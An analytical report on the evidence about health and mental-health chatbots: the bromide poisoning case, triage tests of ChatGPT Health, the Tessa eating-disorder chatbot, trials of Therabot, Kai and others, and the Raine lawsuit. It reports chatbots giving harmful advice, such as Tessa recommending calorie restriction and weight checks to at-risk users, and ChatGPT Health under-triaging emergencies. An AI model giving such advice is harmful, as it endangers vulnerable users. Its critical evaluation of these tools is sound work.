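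An odd blood result pointed to the cause. Doctors routinely subtract the main negative ions in the blood, chloride and bicarbonate, from the main positive one, sodium. The result, called the anion gap, is normally above zero. In this man it was

$$141 - (126 + 36) = -21$$

which suggested that the chloride figure of 126 was wrong. The hospital's chloride test also reacts to bromide. A dedicated test later found 1,700 mg of bromide per litre of blood, more than 230 times the top of the normal range.

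Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* explains that bromide is similar to chloride in size and charge, so it can pass through the chloride channels of nerve cells and disrupt brain activity. Bromide poisoning, or bromism, was once common because many sedatives contained bromide. Eichenberger and colleagues note that bromism may have contributed to up to 8% of psychiatric admissions in the early 20th century.

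Once the psychosis eased, the man told the doctors he had read that table salt (sodium chloride) was unhealthy, but could find only advice on cutting down on sodium. Having studied nutrition in college, he decided to experiment on himself by cutting out chloride instead. He left hospital after three weeks and was still well, without medication, two weeks later.

The case report contains three kinds of evidence:

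| Basis | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Hospital tests and observation | A very high bromide level, psychosis, and recovery as the blood results returned to normal |
| The man's own account | Three months of eating sodium bromide, which he bought online after reading on ChatGPT that bromide can replace chloride |
| The doctors' inference | That he used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0, and that its reply was probably about other uses, such as cleaning |

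The diagnosis is secure, but ChatGPT's part in the poisoning is much less certain. The doctors did not have the man's chat log and say they will never know exactly what he read. News reports were often more definite. Al-Sibai wrote in *Man Follows ChatGPT's Advice and Poisons Himself* that the man asked for a good alternative to table salt and that ChatGPT advised sodium bromide. If so, the chatbot recommended eating a poison. But he may instead have asked a general chemistry question and misapplied a correct but incomplete answer. The case report is consistent with either version, though the doctors lean towards the second.

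One case also cannot show how much difference the chatbot made. The man already distilled his own water and followed an extremely restrictive vegetarian diet that had left him short of several vitamins. Without ChatGPT, he might still have tried something dangerous, though probably not sodium bromide.

In a reply quoted by The Jerusalem Post, OpenAI said that its terms rule out using ChatGPT to treat any health condition, and that it has trained its systems to encourage people to seek professional guidance. The restriction on treatment doesn't quite apply here, because the man was trying to eat more healthily, which is a common reason to consult a health coach, rather than treating a condition.

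### A true statement in the wrong setting

The doctors also asked ChatGPT 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with. The reply included bromide and a statement that context mattered, but no specific health warning. ChatGPT also did not ask why they wanted to know, as they presumed a medical professional would. Live Science reports that they asked how to remove chloride from the diet, but the case report does not mention that wording. The difference is important because a question about diet indicates that someone intends to eat the substitute.

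If the doctors' guess about the original reply is right, the error developed in four steps:

1. The man wanted to remove chloride from his food.
2. He asked what could replace chloride, without making it clear that he meant to eat the replacement.
3. ChatGPT named bromide, which is a correct answer for some cleaning products.
4. He applied the answer to his diet.

A fact-checker who saw only the third step might find nothing wrong with it. Even a source that discusses food can mislead someone who overlooks its purpose. *Bromide of Sodium*, a medical note from 1871, is about giving epilepsy patients measured doses of sodium bromide. It recommends mixing the drug into food in place of common salt, which tastes similar, but does not suggest that anyone else should use it as a seasoning.

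A human coach would normally have learned the man's goal before suggesting anything. A chatbot could also ask what the replacement is for, and warn that bromide is unsafe to eat in case the user ignores the question. But asking about everything would be tiresome, as users of the least popular Gemini coach in the study by Srinivas and colleagues found. Such questions are best kept for cases where an answer would be safe for one purpose and dangerous for another.

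Newer chatbots seem to handle the salt question better, though two tests in August 2025 gave different results. Anderson (2025), in *After using ChatGPT, man swaps his salt for sodium bromide*, asked the free version of ChatGPT how to replace chloride in the diet. It first asked about the goal, and it listed bromide only as an option for cleaning and disinfecting. The news site 404 Media got a worse result, according to Al-Sibai. When it asked "what can chloride be replaced with?", ChatGPT offered sodium bromide, then asked for more context but gave no warning. The results may differ because the tests reached different versions of ChatGPT, or because only Anderson's question mentioned diet.

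For *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* (2026), Illingworth put the man's question and five common health questions to four chatbots in October. None of the chatbots repeated the bromide error, and Illingworth considered their answers good apart from what they left out. That is encouraging, but developers have had more than a year to learn about this widely reported case. Testing other substances that are safe for cleaning but unsafe to eat would better show whether the underlying problem remains.

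Nobody knows how many similar cases there are. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) argues that such harms are largely invisible because a chatbot's advice usually leaves no record outside the company's platform, whereas a doctor's advice leaves a chart entry and a drug reaction produces a report. It proposes giving users a legal right to their own health conversations and setting up a system to collect reports of harm, as regulators already do for medicines. Both measures would have helped the man's doctors, but they would do less for people who never connect their illness with a chatbot, a problem that DeVerna and colleagues also recognise.

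### Nutrition answers in a wider test

One poisoning is weak evidence about the quality of chatbots' ordinary diet advice, which many people now rely on. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a paper on testing medical chatbots, cites a poll in which 32% of American adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year.

A larger study appeared in *BMJ Open* in 2026. According to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, DeepSeek and Grok ten questions on each of five subjects, including nutrition and athletic performance. The chatbots gave 250 answers, 50 of them on nutrition. Half of all the answers were "somewhat" or "highly" problematic (BMJ Group, *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic*). epocrates' *Confident answers, shaky facts* (2026), a summary for doctors, lists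 nutrition among the areas of particular risk.

The audit is useful mainly as a warning that chatbots gave fluent but unreliable answers on the topics where people most need a reliable source. We can't conclude from it that half of what chatbots tell people about food is wrong, because the researchers deliberately chose subjects that already attract misinformation, and a question about a fashionable diet is harder than one about how to cook lentils. They also ran the test in February 2025, so the figure describes models that are now well out of date.

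### What happens when people do the asking

In an audit with fixed questions, the researchers decide what the chatbot needs to know. Users have to decide this themselves, and the bromide case probably went wrong at that step. A team led by the University of Oxford tested the step directly in a study described in *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation* (Flashman, 2026). The researchers gave each of 1,298 British adults one of ten medical scenarios, ranging from a common cold to much more serious conditions, and randomly assigned them to use an LLM or their usual sources, such as a web search. Participants then had to name the likely condition and choose what to do next, such as seeing a family doctor or going to hospital.

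*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* also reports that the models, when given the scenarios directly, identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right next step in 56.3%. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% and 44.2% of cases, respectively. They did no better than people who used their usual sources.

The gap of about 60 points in identifying conditions means that the models' medical knowledge was not the main obstacle to that task. For choosing the next step, however, the gap was only about 12 points and the models alone were wrong more than four times in ten, so better communication would not have been enough.

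The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* lists three problems in the conversations. People often didn't know which facts to provide, small changes in wording led to very different answers, and replies mixed good and bad advice that users could not tell apart. Riddle (2026), in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, gives the example of two participants who had the same scenario about a life-threatening condition. One described "the worst headache I've ever had", and the chatbot told that person to go to the emergency room. The other left those words out, and the chatbot advised taking aspirin and staying at home.

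Users of voice assistants also left out important facts in the 2018 experiment by Bickmore and colleagues, and an LLM can't take omitted facts into account either.

The participants were pretending to be ill, and a person with a real headache might describe it more fully. OpenAI told Riddle that the experiment used an older version of ChatGPT and that it had since dealt with some of the problems. That may be true, and newer models may also be better at asking for missing facts. But showing this would require repeating the experiment with people and current models. Higher scores on medical exams would not be enough, because the models in the Oxford experiment could already give most of the correct answers.

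### Independent tests of ChatGPT Health

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health and wellness questions. OpenAI says the product is not intended for diagnosis or treatment (Healthcare Brew, 2026). The next month, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) published the first independent safety test, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. Triage means deciding how urgently someone needs care.

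Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes how the team wrote 60 scenarios and three doctors decided how urgent each one was. The team then varied details such as the patient's race, gender or insurance, or added a relative who played down the symptoms. The 16 versions of each scenario produced 960 responses in total.

ChatGPT Health recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes, but it advised less urgent care than the doctors did in 51.6% of the clear emergencies. It also recommended too much care for 64.8% of the people who could have stayed at home. In one asthma scenario, it identified early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised waiting. Its alerts about a suicide crisis line appeared more consistently in lower-risk scenarios than when a user described a specific plan for self-harm.

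OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect how people use ChatGPT. The researchers had asked for one of four letters and told the chatbot not to ask questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined this objection and found another reason for caution. The emergency figure comes from only four scenarios, two about asthma and two about a dangerous complication of diabetes:

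$$\frac{33}{4 \times 16} = \frac{33}{64} \approx 51.6\%$$

With four scenarios, a chatbot that always failed on one would miss 25% of "emergencies". ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four in their standard versions, without the added variations.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues then gave the same four scenarios to six other models in different formats:

| Question and answer format | Emergencies under-triaged |
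|---|---|
| Original prompt, answer by letter | 17% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message, answer in prose | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message, answer by letter | 21% |

OpenAI was right that the format matters, but the more natural format made these results worse. In all the prose misses, the chatbot recommended same-day care instead of going to the emergency department at once. In many of the prose answers, it also told the patient to seek emergency care if a further check gave a worrying result, as a chatbot might reasonably do in a longer conversation. A test that ends after one reply can't show whether the patient would have carried out the check.

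Across all 60 scenarios, accuracy varied much less with format, from 79% to 84%. The team had no access to ChatGPT Health, so these results don't show that it is safe either. The 51.6% figure is good evidence that ChatGPT Health could miss emergencies, but not of how often it does.

Later models have produced lower figures, though on different questions. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that among 50 responses to high-risk questions about breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged four, Gemini 3.5 Flash eight and Grok 4.1 eleven.

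These tests matter for coaching because someone who asks for an exercise plan may also mention chest pain. But the tests would not detect diet advice that suits most people and is dangerous for a few, which is the kind Tessa gave.

### Tessa's scripted version

Tessa began as a rule-based chatbot that led users through prepared conversations about body image and related subjects. Researchers adapted it from Student Bodies, an online programme for preventing eating disorders, and it ran on software from the company Cass.

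Fitzsimmons-Craft, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention*, randomly assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to Tessa or a waitlist. Concern about weight and shape fell more in the Tessa group, with an effect size of 0.20 after three months and 0.19 after six. These effects are small, and comparing Tessa with a waitlist may have inflated them. Tessa made no significant difference to depression, anxiety or how far the women accepted thinness as an ideal.

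The result for eating disorders themselves was more impressive. After six months, the odds of remaining free of an eating disorder were 2.13 times as high in the Tessa group as in the waitlist group (95% confidence interval 1.26 to 3.59). If, for example, 80% of women on a waitlist stayed free of an eating disorder, this ratio would imply about 89% with Tessa. That would be a valuable benefit from a cheap program, though another trial would need to confirm it.

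The scripts also had problems. In *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (2022), Chan and colleagues reviewed up to 52,129 comments from 2,409 users over six months. Tessa's most common fault was failing to respond sensibly to replies its designers had not expected. The team wrote new responses and limited what users could type in some places.

### The helpline closes and the software changes

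The US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) offered Tessa to the public and also ran a helpline with a small paid staff and many volunteers. In March 2023, days after the helpline's staff voted to form a union, NEDA told them the helpline would close. NPR reported that May that the staff had accused NEDA of retaliating. NEDA denied this and attributed the closure to long waits, growing numbers of callers in crisis and the legal risk of relying on volunteers to help them. It also said that Tessa was not a replacement for the helpline.

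These were real difficulties, but Tessa did not solve them. The trial had tested it as prevention for women at risk, but people who contact a helpline may already be seriously ill. Whatever NEDA intended, some people who could no longer reach a volunteer were likely to try the chatbot.

By then, Tessa was no longer the program tested in the trial, because Cass had added a feature that used generative AI to answer questions. In late May 2023, Sharon Maxwell, a campaigner who had recovered from an eating disorder, publicly reported that Tessa had advised her to restrict calories and check her weight regularly. The psychologist Alexis Conason also tried it and published screenshots of similar advice. NEDA withdrew Tessa on 30 May, the same week the helpline was due to close.

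NEDA said that the advice went against its policies and core beliefs, and that it had not known about the generative feature and would not have approved it. Cass told NPR that the feature was part of a system upgrade and that its contract with NEDA covered it. Both accounts could be true if the contract let Cass upgrade the software without asking NEDA. Fitzsimmons-Craft told NPR that the version her team had designed could not depart from its script.

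NEDA also said that more than 2,500 people had used Tessa without it hearing of such a problem. This is reassuring only if someone was reading the conversations, as the researchers had done with the scripted version. Maxwell and Conason found the fault by asking about weight loss, an obvious topic for users of an eating-disorder chatbot to raise. A short test with the same questions would probably have found it before release.

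The trial tested Tessa with a particular set of scripts, so its results did not apply to the later version that could write its own replies. Any chatbot that changes after its trial raises this problem to some degree. Sweetch, the diabetes-prevention app, received updates during its trial, whereas Tessa's largest change came afterwards. A trial of the generative chatbot Therabot has since included people at risk of eating disorders, but it does not provide evidence about Tessa.

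### Ordinary advice for the wrong person

Much of Tessa's advice would have been ordinary in other settings, such as a diabetes-prevention programme. But restricting food and constantly checking weight can be symptoms of an eating disorder, and a chatbot that recommends them to someone with the illness may reinforce it.

A reviewer who didn't know who had received one of Tessa's replies might therefore have rated it as harmless. Pre-release testing needs to take account of the user as well as the message. Researchers could send a chatbot the same request for a diet plan several times, first on its own, then with a passing remark about skipping meals, and finally with a statement that the user has an eating disorder. A safe coach should change its answer, or at least ask a question, before the user discloses the disorder.

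Tessa could simply have refused to give any weight-loss advice, since everyone who came to it through an eating-disorder charity was potentially at risk. A general-purpose chatbot that did the same would turn away many people whom the advice would help. It can ask about eating disorders first, but people often hide them, and someone who badly wants a diet plan has a reason to answer no.

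## Therabot and later trials of mental-health chatbots

Nobody had tested Tessa's generative feature in a trial before users discovered its faults. Researchers at Dartmouth College were more careful with Therabot, a generative chatbot for treating depression, anxiety and eating problems. They began work on it in 2019, and in March 2025 the journal *NEJM AI* published their trial, the first randomised trial of a generative therapy chatbot. People with access to Therabot improved more than people on a waitlist, but staff monitored the conversations and sometimes had to step in. Researchers compared three later chatbots with other forms of help. One did no better than ChatGPT, one did no better than a workbook, and one did better than group therapy for anxiety.

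### How Therabot learned to reply

The Dartmouth team first trained its model on conversations about mental health from internet forums and on transcripts of psychotherapy sessions. According to MedPath's *First Clinical Trial Shows AI Therapy Bot Effective for Depression and Anxiety*, the model's replies resembled a caricature of a therapist, with "hmm-hmm" and "go on" followed by attributing the patient's problems to their mother. A language model learns to produce text typical of its training data, and a typical line from a therapy transcript isn't much use on its own.

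The team then developed its own training set of expert dialogues between therapists and patients, based on CBT. Psychologists and psychiatrists advised throughout. When the researchers evaluated earlier versions, more than 90% of the replies were consistent with good practice. That was enough to justify a trial, although as many as one reply in ten might not meet that standard.

### The trial and the 51% figure

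*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau) reports a trial of Therabot in 210 adults recruited through advertisements on Meta's platforms. Participants had major depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 of them to Therabot and 104 to a waitlist. The app prompted users every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four.

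Everyone filled in questionnaires after four and eight weeks. The trial measured depression with the PHQ-9, which covers how often a person has had each of nine symptoms in the past two weeks and is scored from 0 to 27. The other main measures were of anxiety and of concern about weight and shape.

Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits*, the university's announcement, reports that symptoms of depression fell by 51% among Therabot users, anxiety by 31% and concerns about weight and body image by 19%. Those figures compare Therabot users with themselves eight weeks earlier. But people on the waitlist got better too. Their PHQ-9 scores fell by an average of 4.22 points, while those of Therabot users fell by 7.93. The estimated effect of access to Therabot is the difference between the two:

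$$7.93 - 4.22 = 3.71 \text{ points}$$

If 7.93 points is 51% of the starting score, that score was about 15.5. A waitlist group that started at the same level would have improved by 27%, so more than half of the 51% improvement would have occurred without Therabot. Depression often eases by itself, and people are more likely to answer an advertisement for treatment when they feel especially bad.

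The published effect sizes are 0.85 to 0.90 for depression, 0.79 to 0.84 for anxiety and 0.63 to 0.82 for concern about weight and shape. They are larger than the usual calculation would give, because the researchers derived them from the odds of reporting a lower score. Dividing the difference in depression by the spread of the changes gives

$$d \approx \frac{3.71}{5.96} \approx 0.62$$

This is a medium effect, and a useful one if it holds up, though the waitlist may have inflated it.

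Nicholas Jacobson, the trial's senior author, called the results comparable to those of "gold-standard cognitive therapy". Nobody in the trial was assigned to a human therapist, so his comparison relies on other trials with other patients. Heinz and colleagues recommend testing Therabot against an active control and against a similar amount of in-person therapy.

### Users' bond with the chatbot

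About 95% of the people offered Therabot used it. They sent an average of 260 messages and spent 6.2 hours with it, roughly the length of eight therapy sessions. These figures appear to cover both months, because the heaviest user was active on 60 days. Use rose at difficult times, such as the middle of the night. On seven-point scales, participants rated Therabot 6.4 for ease of use, 5.3 for satisfaction and 4.9 for similarity to a real therapist.

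They also filled in the Working Alliance Inventory, as Laura's users had. Therabot averaged 3.59 on a scale from 1 to 5, which the researchers described as similar to scores in ordinary outpatient therapy. Other chatbots have scored at least as well. Beatty, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)*, found an average of 3.64 among 1,205 users of the CBT chatbot Wysa within five days of installing it. A bond reported so quickly is hard to interpret, because users may simply have found the chatbot pleasant and attentive, which is enough to agree with many of the items.

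As with the voice coach Lumen, a stronger bond may be a result of improvement rather than a cause. Measuring the bond early helps a little in telling which came first. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study of the chatbot Ash, found that bond scores in week 2 predicted depression in week 6, though they accounted for only about 9% of the variation. This association could also have arisen because some people had already begun to feel better by week 2.

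### Twenty-eight interventions by staff

If Therabot detects suicidal thoughts, it shows a button for calling emergency services or a crisis line. According to CrisisTalk, users can also continue the conversation, and Therabot will try to provide crisis support.

During the trial, researchers also reviewed the conversations and stood ready to contact participants. Staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, and another 13 times to correct inappropriate replies from the chatbot, such as medical advice. These 28 interventions were very few relative to the roughly 26,000 messages users sent, but they amounted to more than one for every four of the 106 participants, although some may have needed several. At the same rate, a service with 100,000 similar users would need about 14,000 safety interventions and 12,000 corrections over the same period.

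The trial therefore tested Therabot together with close staff supervision, and it can't show what would have happened in those 28 cases without it. The crisis button might have been enough in most of them, but that is a guess, and the trial is not evidence for releasing the chatbot unsupervised. Michael Heinz, the first author, said that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health". People who turn to ChatGPT for emotional support usually have nobody monitoring their conversations.

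Dartmouth College funded the trial. Jacobson and Heinz have since founded a company, Therabot Labs, to bring the chatbot into use with clinical monitoring, which gives them a commercial interest in it. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reported in July that Therabot was in beta testing, with several trials in clinical settings finishing or about to start.

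### What happens with a tougher comparison

All the studies below measured depression with the PHQ-9, and all except Therabot's measured anxiety with the GAD-7, a similar questionnaire scored from 0 to 21. The last two columns show the difference in score change between the chatbot and comparison groups, with negative numbers favouring the chatbot.

| Chatbot | Compared with | People in study | Weeks | Depression | Anxiety |
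|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | Waitlist | 210 | 8 | −3.7 | Different scale |
| Kai | Waitlist | 977 | 12 | −1.9 | −2.1 |
| ChatMind | No treatment | 147 | 3 | −2.7 | −2.0 (n.s.) |
| ChatMind | ChatGPT | 147 | 3 | −0.2 (n.s.) | −0.6 (n.s.) |
| Limbic Care | CBT workbook | 540 | 6 | −0.2 (n.s.) | +0.8 (n.s.) |
| Kai | Group therapy | 977 | 12 | −0.7 (n.s.) | −2.1 |
| Ash | Nobody | 305 | 10 | Unknown | Unknown |

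(n.s. = not statistically significant, after correction for multiple tests where the researchers made one.)

For depression, the chatbots' advantage is 1.9 to 3.7 points over no intervention and less than one point over another intervention. The results for anxiety are less consistent because of Kai.

### ChatMind against ChatGPT

*Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (Psychiatric News, 2025) quotes Heinz and colleagues' argument that companion chatbots are not trained or evaluated for treating clinical-level symptoms. That is true, but it doesn't show that a specially built chatbot works better. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, 2026) describes a Czech-led pilot that compared the two directly, mostly with participants in the United States and Canada.

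One group was asked to complete nine sessions with ChatMind, an app that uses solution-focused therapy. The app asks about the user's problem and hopes, then guides them towards a small step that might help. A second group had nine conversations with ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, about whatever was bothering them, and a third group received no intervention.

Depression scores fell more with either chatbot than with no treatment, by 2.7 points with ChatMind and 2.5 points with ChatGPT. Both differences are below the 3.3 points that Kuta gives as the smallest change patients are likely to find meaningful. Neither chatbot significantly improved anxiety, well-being or a second measure of depression.

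The pilot was too small to show that the two chatbots are equally good. The confidence interval for their difference in depression runs from an effect of 0.46 in ChatMind's favour to 0.39 in ChatGPT's. But the pilot does show that developers can't assume a therapeutic script adds value.

Only 39% of the ChatMind group did all nine sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group, though the ChatMind figure was tracked by the app and the ChatGPT figure was reported by users. The paper also reports dropout inconsistently. In the text, 64% of the ChatMind group completed the final survey, about the same as in the other groups. In the table of participants, 66% of the ChatMind group dropped out, compared with 47% and 44% in the others. If the table is right, ChatMind's results depend heavily on statistical assumptions about the participants who dropped out.

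European Union funds and a university grant paid for the work. Kuta worked for the company that owns ChatMind and had helped develop the app, but researchers outside the company analysed the data.

### Kai against group therapy

*Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, April 2026) reports the main results of by far the largest of these trials. The researchers assigned 995 distressed university students in Israel to 12 weeks of the chatbot Kai, 12 weekly sessions of group therapy led by a psychologist, or a waitlist. Kai works through WhatsApp or iMessage and combines open conversation with exercises from CBT and other therapies.

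A second paper gives more detail on what appears to be the same trial, with 977 students (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health*). It doesn't explain why the number is different. Average anxiety scores changed as follows:

| | Start | 12 weeks | 3 months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kai | 7.22 | 6.31 | 6.18 |
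| Group therapy | 7.47 | 8.65 | 8.53 |
| Waitlist | 7.50 | 8.66 | 8.78 |

Kai's advantage of 2.1 points is an effect size of about 0.43. However, Kai users improved by only 0.9 points. More than half of the gap arose because the other two groups got worse.

Anat Shoshani told HCPLive that the trial took place during a prolonged period of stress in Israel (*Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD*). Kai may have protected students from some of that stress, because they could use it at the moment they felt anxious. A before-and-after study would have missed most of such a benefit.

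The result is much weaker evidence of how Kai compares with good human therapy. Students in group therapy did no better on anxiety than students on the waiting list, so this version of group therapy was a weak standard to beat. The groups had about 20 members, which left little time for each person in a 90-minute session. Group therapy did help with depression, but Kai's additional advantage there was small and not significant after correction. Shoshani said she would not describe the AI as "better than therapy".

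Kai was also available all day and adapted to each user, while the groups met once a week and followed a shared plan. A fairer test of the conversation itself would keep the timetable the same. *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms*, a 2026 trial in China, did this by letting participants use its GPT-3.5 chatbot only during scheduled sessions. However, that design removes the convenience that may be a chatbot's main strength.

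Lonely students wrote about twice as much to Kai as the least lonely and had larger reductions in anxiety. Shoshani and colleagues suggest that the lonely students benefited because they used Kai more, but feeling helped is also a reason to keep writing, and the same difficulty arises with the diabetes app Sweetch. The researchers measured loneliness only at the start, so the trial can't show whether Kai left these students less lonely or more reliant on a chatbot for company.

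There are two further reasons for caution. Shoshani is chief psychologist at Kai.ai, although an independent assistant randomised the participants and the analysts did not know who was in which group. The second paper also calls the trial pre-registered, but gives a registration date of 12 May 2025, a month after data collection began.

### Limbic Care against a workbook

The trial of Limbic Care had the closest match between treatment and comparison. Limbic Care is an app with a chatbot that uses an LLM to guide people through CBT exercises. Its developers ran the trial, assigning 322 American adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression to the app and 218 to a PDF workbook with the same CBT material. Participants were paid for filling in surveys but not for using the app or the workbook.

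People opened the app 2.4 times as often as the workbook and spent almost four times as long with it (61 minutes over six weeks, compared with 16), but the app group's symptoms did not improve more than the workbook group's. Anxiety fell by 2.7 points in the app group and 3.5 in the workbook group, and depression fell by about 3 points in both. About 83% of each group completed the last weekly survey, so uneven dropout is unlikely to explain the result.

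The developers emphasise that people who used the app's personalised "guided sessions" more had larger reductions in anxiety. Only 30% of the app group ever completed a session, and those who chose to may have been more motivated to begin with. The finding is therefore a reason to run another trial rather than evidence that the sessions work.

It is hard to believe that 16 minutes with a workbook, spread over six weeks, caused a 3.5-point fall in anxiety. Most of that improvement probably came from the passage of time and from recruiting people when their scores were high. In any study without a comparison group, this improvement would look like a success for the product.

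### Ash without a comparison

Slingshot AI trained its commercial chatbot, Ash, on more than 100,000 hours of anonymised material, including transcripts of real therapy. Hull and colleagues followed 305 users for ten weeks. Depression and anxiety improved, with effect sizes of 0.93 and 0.79 respectively, and users also reported less loneliness and more social support.

Those effects are not directly comparable to Therabot's, because they measure change within one group rather than the difference between two. They do look similar, and Hull and colleagues call the two sets of results consistent. The researchers acknowledge that they had no comparison group, but argue that the change was larger than one would expect from placebo or natural recovery. They may be right, but their benchmarks for placebo and recovery come from other studies, and the way the Ash sample was selected probably made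 the results look better. It included only users who completed at least one follow-up survey, which left out anyone who tried Ash once, disliked it and quit.

Even in this group, the analysis classed 48% of users as non-responders. The share of users who held at least one session fell from 97% in the first fortnight to 43% in weeks 7 to 10. Hull and Zhang work for Slingshot AI, and the other two authors are at universities.

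### How long benefits last, and for whom

In the Therabot trial, the advantage for depression was 3.5 points at four weeks and 3.7 at eight. This is encouraging, but participants could use Therabot throughout the second month, so the result doesn't show what happens when people stop using it. The ChatMind and Limbic Care trials don't show this either, because they ended when the treatment did.

Kai has the best evidence of a lasting effect. Three months after the programme, its users still had anxiety scores about 2 points lower than the waitlist group, who had not yet been offered treatment. About 36% of the students did not complete that assessment, and all the scores were self-reported, as Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* notes. None of these studies followed people for a year, which matters for depression because it often returns.

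The trials also leave out many of the people most likely to need help. The Kai researchers excluded students with psychosis, acute suicidal thoughts or severe psychiatric conditions, and anyone in therapy or on psychiatric medication. The Ash study excluded people with psychosis, severe addiction or active suicidal thoughts. Limbic Care's developers turned away people who said they were at risk of harming themselves, were already in therapy or drank more than a modest amount. The ChatMind trial excluded anyone in treatment for a psychiatric condition.

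These are reasonable precautions in a trial, but an app store can't enforce them. MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* (2026) cites a survey in which nearly half of people with a self-reported mental disorder had used a chatbot, and says that many people in therapy also use one. Few of these users resemble a student who has mild anxiety and no other care. The trial in *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* involved more typical patients, offering Wysa to people on waiting lists for talking therapy in London, but approval delays cut recruitment from seven months to four and a half.

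### Looking for harm

Researchers paid little attention to harm in the earlier generation of chatbots. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a 2026 review, attributes this largely to scripting, which left rule-based programs such as Woebot little room to produce anything unexpected. This explanation does not apply to generative chatbots. Yet the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* cites a systematic review in which only two of many trials had explicitly monitored adverse events, though it adds that newer studies have begun to do so.

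The number of adverse events recorded in a trial depends heavily on whether researchers ask about them. Limbic Care's developers asked every participant each week whether anything had harmed their physical or mental health. About 37% of the app group and 38% of the workbook group reported at least one event, which could be anything from a fall to stress at work. None of the serious events was related to the treatment. The workbook group's similar rate shows that roughly this many people report such events over six weeks even without the app.

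Kuta, by contrast, says that no adverse events were reported in the ChatMind trial but doesn't describe any regular attempt to ask about them. Baranwal (2026), in *Conversational AI platform provides Modest Mental Health Benefits in Students*, says that Kai had no serious adverse effects. Clinicians reviewed risky conversations with Kai as they happened and could contact the student, but Baranwal doesn't say how often they reviewed conversations or contacted students.

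The Therabot trial shows how much the definition of an adverse event matters. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, a report on another student chatbot, says that Heinz and colleagues noted no adverse events, although staff had stepped in 15 times over safety concerns. Both can be true, because suicidal thoughts are a symptom of depression and not necessarily a result of the treatment. To find out whether Therabot made these thoughts more or less common, the researchers would have had to check for them equally closely in both groups, but people on the waitlist had no conversations for staff to read.

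Automated alerts have a similar limitation. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* describes a pilot in which 8% of users set off an alert, and reviewers decided that none of them needed a call. Ash's software flagged 76 of 7,493 sessions, and clinicians agreed with every flag. They also checked 1,200 random sessions and found no missed crises. This is a good sign, but with a sample that size, the true rate of missed crises could still be about 1 in 400, or some 18 across the study. Alerts also can't detect a user who becomes more isolated, or who puts off seeing a doctor because the chatbot seems to be enough.

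It would be more reliable to ask both groups the same questions at fixed times and to keep contacting people who stop using the chatbot. Hull and colleagues report that depression had worsened by week 6 in only 5 of the 218 Ash users who had a score that week. Another 87 users had no score, and people whose depression is getting worse may well be among the first to stop answering surveys.

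## General-purpose chatbots as emotional support: the Raine case

In the Therabot trial, staff read the conversations and intervened when one worried them. Adam Raine's parents say that the 16-year-old from California told ChatGPT about his suicidal thoughts for months and that nobody intervened. Adam died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents are suing OpenAI. No court has decided whether ChatGPT contributed to his death. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, and its estimates imply that more than a million people a week show signs of suicidal planning while using ChatGPT. Nobody knows how often ChatGPT helps or harms these people.

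(Anyone in the United States who is thinking about suicide can call or text 988 at any hour, and many other countries have similar lines.)

Ryan McBain and colleagues surveyed 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21 in early 2025 and published the results in *JAMA Network Open*. About 13% had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous, rising to 22% among those aged 18 to 21. Two thirds of all who had done so asked at least monthly. The numbers are probably higher now, since ChatGPT has grown to more than 900 million weekly users in total, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026).

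### What the family alleges

The family's lawyers, Edelson PC, set out their case most fully in the *First Amended Complaint* of October 2025. A complaint is one side's account of what it intends to prove. A court can check this one's quotations from Adam's conversations against the full transcripts, but its claims about OpenAI's motives are much harder to establish.

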